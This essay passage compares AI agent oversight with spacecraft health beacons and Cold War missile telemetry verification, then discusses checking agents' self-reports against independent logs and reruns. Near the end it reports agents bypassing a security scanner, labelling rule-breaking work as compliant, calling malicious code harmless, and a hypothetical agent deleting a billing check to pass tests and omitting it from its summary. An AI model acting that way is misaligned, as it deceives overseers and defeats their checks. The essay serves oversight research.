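A reactor's list of safety functions is more complete than an AI agent's because the functions all guard against one kind of harm, the escape of radioactive material from the fuel. Physics determines what keeps that material in place, so engineers can work backwards from the harm to the functions and then to the readings. The harm an agent can do depends on its task and tools. Deleted records, leaked files and bad safety research have no common physical cause, and a display adequate for a coding agent might be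 useless for one that gives medical advice.

The nuclear industry learned which failures deserved attention only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before then, the NRC concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, although a major study had shown in 1974 that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. US plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation by the time of the accident, and the President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within that period.

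The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power and the staff blocked the leak after about 20 minutes, so the damage was minor. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core.

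AI companies have already had incidents of this kind, which did little harm but could have been much worse with a more capable agent or a more sensitive system. A first list of safety functions would have gaps, and these incidents are the best available way to find them. For each incident, a company could check whether any reading on its display would have changed. If none would, either the list is missing a safety function or no instrument measures one that is already listed, and other companies' displays probably have the same gap.

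## Spacecraft that summarise themselves, and missile tests watched by a rival

At a US nuclear plant, the emergency data link stays closed until the staff declare an emergency. NASA has gone further with some spacecraft by letting onboard software decide when people on the ground need data. In missile tests, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted data that the other had reasons to hide, so neither would have accepted the other's word that all was well.

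### Four tones from Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technologies, including one meant to relieve a shortage of antennas. Distant probes report to Earth through the large dishes of the Deep Space Network, and NASA was planning more missions than the dishes could easily serve. Downloading routine health data took hours of antenna time every week, and engineers then had to analyse it.

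In the beacon experiment, software assessed the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four radio tones. The tone definitions below come from the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory report on the test, *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues.

| Tone | What it tells the ground | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No need to download engineering data | All functions work as expected |
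| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device reset itself to clear a passing error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or data could be lost or the problem could get worse | The memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | Intervene immediately | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft can't recover alone |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna points away from Earth, or a fault has stopped the signal | |

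A choice among four tones carries two bits. DeCoste and colleagues warn against thinking of the tone as a small amount of telemetry, because that makes it easy to argue for a little more. They describe it as a command that tells the ground staff how soon to listen. A receiver can also detect a tone when the signal is too weak to carry data, so a smaller antenna is enough.

The beacon software chose "urgent" only when the spacecraft's fault protection met a problem it couldn't correct and put the spacecraft into standby. It chose "interesting" or "important" by comparing sensor readings with limits that engineers had set, which is a practical version of event-based sampling. It monitored 76 channels, most of them temperatures and electrical readings. The limits could vary with what the spacecraft was doing, since a reading that is normal during a turn may be alarming during a quiet cruise.

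If a tone indicated that contact was needed, the spacecraft sent a summary, with the most important data first. The summary began with an overview of events since the last contact. It then gave "episodes", which were detailed readings from the sensor that had crossed its limit and from related sensors, from the minutes before and after. Occasional snapshots of every channel filled the gaps. An engineer could therefore examine the evidence behind an alarm rather than rely on the tone alone.

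### Results and projected savings

The tones worked as signals. In three tests in April 1999, the onboard software set the tone, and the engineer on the ground didn't know which one to expect. The detector found the "interesting" tone each time. In most of the other tests, people on the ground had chosen the tones beforehand.

The experiment provided much less evidence about whether the spacecraft could judge its own health. The software to send the urgent tone when the spacecraft entered standby was on board, but the team never enabled it. The flight team also did not rely on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition.

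False alarms were common at first. Many of the original limits were in the wrong units. A programming error then turned readings above 127 into negative numbers. Later alarms came when the spacecraft turned to photograph its surroundings for navigation, which pushed temperature and power readings outside their usual ranges. The engineers knew that this was normal, but the software had not been set up to allow for it. Other alarms that seemed false were real events. The software sampled the spacecraft's sensors once a second and caught brief peaks that the less frequent data sent to Earth had always missed.

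The savings are projected for the mission's second phase. Without the beacon, the team planned one eight-hour and one four-hour contact a week, or 48 hours of antenna time over four weeks. With the beacon, the team would need two eight-hour contacts and four half-hour tone checks over the same period, or 18 hours. That would save 30 hours of antenna time, then worth $18,248, as well as some of the engineers' time.

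A beacon can also reduce risk if the alternative is no signal at all. Deep Space 1's ion engine pushed gently for weeks at a time, and a long interruption could have made the spacecraft miss its target. With one contact a week, the engine could have been off for up to a week before anyone knew. A beacon tone between contacts would have shortened that delay.

### New Horizons asleep

New Horizons, which NASA launched towards Pluto in 2006, put a similar scheme into regular use. It hibernates for long stretches of its flight, with much of its equipment switched off to reduce wear and free up staff and antennas. Its computer keeps checking the spacecraft's health and sends a tone once a week. Stern (2017), who leads the mission, explains in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* that one of the seven possible tones is "green", meaning all is well, and the others are shades of "red". He counted only a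 handful of red tones in about 250 weeks of hibernation before the Pluto flyby.

The longest hibernation so far ended on June 23, 2026, after 321 days. Every weekly tone had been green, and the spacecraft woke in good health, according to NASA (2026). Each tone was one of seven and so carried at most 2.8 bits. The 46 weekly tones together carried at most about 130 bits, roughly the size of sixteen letters of ordinary computer text. During the hibernation, three instruments kept collecting scientific data, which the spacecraft stored to send after it woke.

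### When a few bits are enough

New Horizons is the strongest case for sparse reporting in any of these industries, but sparse reporting works there because little happens on board during hibernation and engineers know the normal range of each sensor. Deep Space 1 had more trouble with false alarms because it was busier.

The spacecraft also has to keep itself safe until help arrives. In June 2026 a signal from New Horizons took 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth, so a command sent in response to an event on board would arrive at least about 18 hours after the event. A constant stream of data would not have shortened that delay. The onboard fault protection had to handle any problem that needed a faster response.

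The tones follow a schedule, so a missing tone is also a warning. When a tone signals a problem, getting the details requires stored records, a free antenna and staff to read the data. Deep Space 1 was weak on antenna access because the network could not assign antennas on demand, and the team would have had to request one by hand.

Finally, the software that picks the tone gains nothing by picking the wrong one. It can still make errors, and outside observation can reveal some that its own reports don't. During one test, the tones changed at slightly different times than the team had predicted. The team traced the difference to an error of 18 to 19 seconds in the conversion between the spacecraft's clock and real time.

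### Why rivals wanted each other's missile data

A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements such as acceleration, temperature and stage separation times. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, explains that receivers on land or at sea collect these signals so engineers can assess the missile. A rival with suitable receivers can also collect them.

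The data mattered because treaties limited properties that nobody can see from outside. One is throw-weight, the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. In space, an onboard accelerometer measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's remaining mass, so:

remaining mass = thrust / measured acceleration

Suppose the last stage has a thrust of 200,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 50 metres per second squared. The remaining mass is then 4,000 kilograms. If the stage and its leftover fuel account for 1,500 kilograms of that, the throw-weight is 2,500 kilograms. If the throw-weight were 5% larger, the accelerometer would read 48.5. These figures are invented, but SALT II, an arms control treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, did use a 5% threshold for some missiles.

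The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could release in tests. Every manoeuvre for aiming and releasing a warhead counted towards the limit, even if the missile released nothing. Telemetry could help a rival count these manoeuvres.

### Encryption under SALT II

Soviet engineers encrypted some of their test data, and the negotiators argued over whether this was allowed. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), Cyrus Vance reported that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted a ban on denying telemetry when doing so impeded verification. But Gromyko had not yet conceded that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, and the Soviet side had claimed that telemetry was irrelevant. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) reports that the next day Vance said a Soviet practice of July 29,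 apparently encryption during a missile test, would break the proposed rule, and Gromyko "did not contradict" him.

The final text of *SALT II* (1979) allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The problem is that the encrypting side decides which measurements are relevant. The other side can't easily prove that a hidden measurement mattered, because it can't read it. The other side could list the measurements it needs, but the list would reveal what its own sensors can't detect.

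The vague wording suited both sides to some extent. The Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that the United States wasn't willing to reveal all its flight data either. Officials in Washington also disagreed about how much the data mattered. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reports that some accused CIA director Stansfield Turner of exaggerating its importance for verification.

The United States never ratified the treaty, though both countries said they would not undercut it. In a January 1984 message to Congress, held by the Reagan Library, President Reagan said that Soviet encryption violated the treaty.

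### From every test to one test a year

START I, the next major treaty, dealt with the problem by removing most of the discretion. With limited exceptions, neither side could deliberately deny telemetry, and each had to hand over recordings from every flight test of its long-range land- and submarine-based missiles. The recordings would have been close to useless to someone who didn't know which bits represented, for example, temperature. The treaty's telemetry protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gave each side 65 days after a test to explain the format of its data. The two countries also supplied each other with playback machines, under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*.

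START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, did not limit the development of new types of missile, so verifying it did not require telemetry, according to the State Department's fact sheet. The two countries still agreed to exchange a smaller amount of telemetry for the sake of openness.

| Agreement | Encryption | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Allowed unless it impeded verification | Whatever it could intercept and read |
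| START I | Banned, with limited exceptions | Recordings of every flight test, with explanations |
| New START | Banned only on launches that a country might offer for exchange | Recordings of up to five launches a year, with explanations |
| Since February 2026 | No limit under these treaties | Whatever it can intercept and read |

In practice the exchange was smaller still. In each year from 2012 to 2019, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed on an exchange of telemetry from one launch per country. Each country chose which of its own launches to share, so it could leave out any test it wanted to hide. This was acceptable for building confidence but would have been a poor way to detect cheating.

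The treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, set strict rules for the chosen launch. The sender had to announce the radio frequencies beforehand, which would have helped the other country record the broadcast itself and compare it with the official copy. The sender also had to identify any gaps in the recording and, where possible, explain them. For every launch, it had to describe the location and encoding of each measurement without referring the recipient to an earlier description. If the recipient found a recording incomplete or unreadable, the sender had to provide an explanation or a better copy. The rules exempted data from the warheads.

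The exchange ended as relations between the two countries broke down. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and that June the United States said it had stopped providing telemetry in response, Inside Defense reported. New START expired in February 2026. Each country can still watch the other's tests with its own radars, satellites and receivers, but it has to work out what the signals mean without the other's explanations, and the other is free to encrypt its telemetry.

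### Which case an agent's report resembles

NASA can accept a spacecraft's summary of itself because the spacecraft has no reason to mislead it. A country watching a rival's missile test wants the original measurements, the means to read them and a second source to check them against, because the rival does have a reason to mislead. An AI agent's summary of its own work could resemble either case, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

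Some agents report their own misconduct, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it bypassed a security scanner. Others make mistakes that look honest. The errors agents made when analysing the Hugging Face transcripts, for example, look more like Deep Space 1's badly set limits than like Soviet encryption.

Other reports were misleading. Claude Mythos Preview labelled rule-breaking work as compliant, and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described malicious code as harmless.

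None of this gives an error rate for ordinary summaries, since most of the cases come from people who were looking for misbehaviour. But in the misleading cases, the agent stood to gain something from the false report, such as a better score or access to a system. The billing agent's summary may also determine whether a colleague approves its change. An overseer can reasonably trust an agent's account of routine details, as NASA trusts a spacecraft's tone, but check any claim that gets the work accepted as it would check a rival's.

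Many such claims are easy to check against separate records. A reviewer could use a test log to confirm that the billing agent's tests passed, and a list of every edited line to find that the agent had deleted the check for double charges, a change the summary left out. The chain of thought might explain the deletion, though such explanations aren't always faithful.

A company can also measure how accurate its agents' summaries are by comparing a random sample of them with independent records. If 20 out of 400 summaries contain a serious error or omission, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The company would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, and for tasks where the agent has more to gain from a false report.

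An AI company's relationship with a government is closer to the missile case than to the spacecraft case, because the company has secrets to protect and may also have failures to hide. New START's requirements to explain gaps and supply a key to the data would suit the transcripts that companies give investigators. Its rule letting the country that conducts the launches choose which ones to share data from would not, as OpenAI's incomplete first selection of Hugging Face transcripts showed.

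### Looking inside and running it again

An AI developer can examine its system far more closely than anyone can in the two older cases. The developer can read a model's activations, copy the model and restart it from an earlier point in its work. Nobody can open up New Horizons, and neither superpower could take apart the other's missile after a test.

| | Spacecraft | Rival's missile | AI agent |
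|---|---|---|---|
| Could a false report benefit its source? | No | Yes | Sometimes, and the overseer may not know when |
| Does the overseer know what to measure? | Mostly | Yes, from the treaty's limits | Only in part |
| What can check the report? | The timing and strength of the radio signal | The overseer's own radars and receivers | Separate logs and the finished work |
| Can the overseer repeat the event? | Partly, on a copy of the computer on Earth | No | Its developer often can |

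Suppose the developer restores the billing run to the moment before the agent deleted the check, and runs it 100 times from there. If the agent deletes the check in 30 of those runs, it is prone to this fault. The developer can then change one thing, such as the instruction to get all the tests passing, and run it another 100 times. If the deletions fall to two, the instruction probably contributed, which a transcript of the original run could only suggest.

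A rerun requires the same version of the model and a copy of the files and tools as they were at the time. The developer can't return a website, or a person who answered the agent's questions, to their earlier state. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test. Rare faults are hard to reproduce. If the agent would delete the check in only one run in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 reruns would show it.

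Most other overseers have fewer of these options. The billing company can repeat the task while its supplier still offers the model, but normally can't see the activations. A government that receives only a written report can't repeat the task or see the activations.
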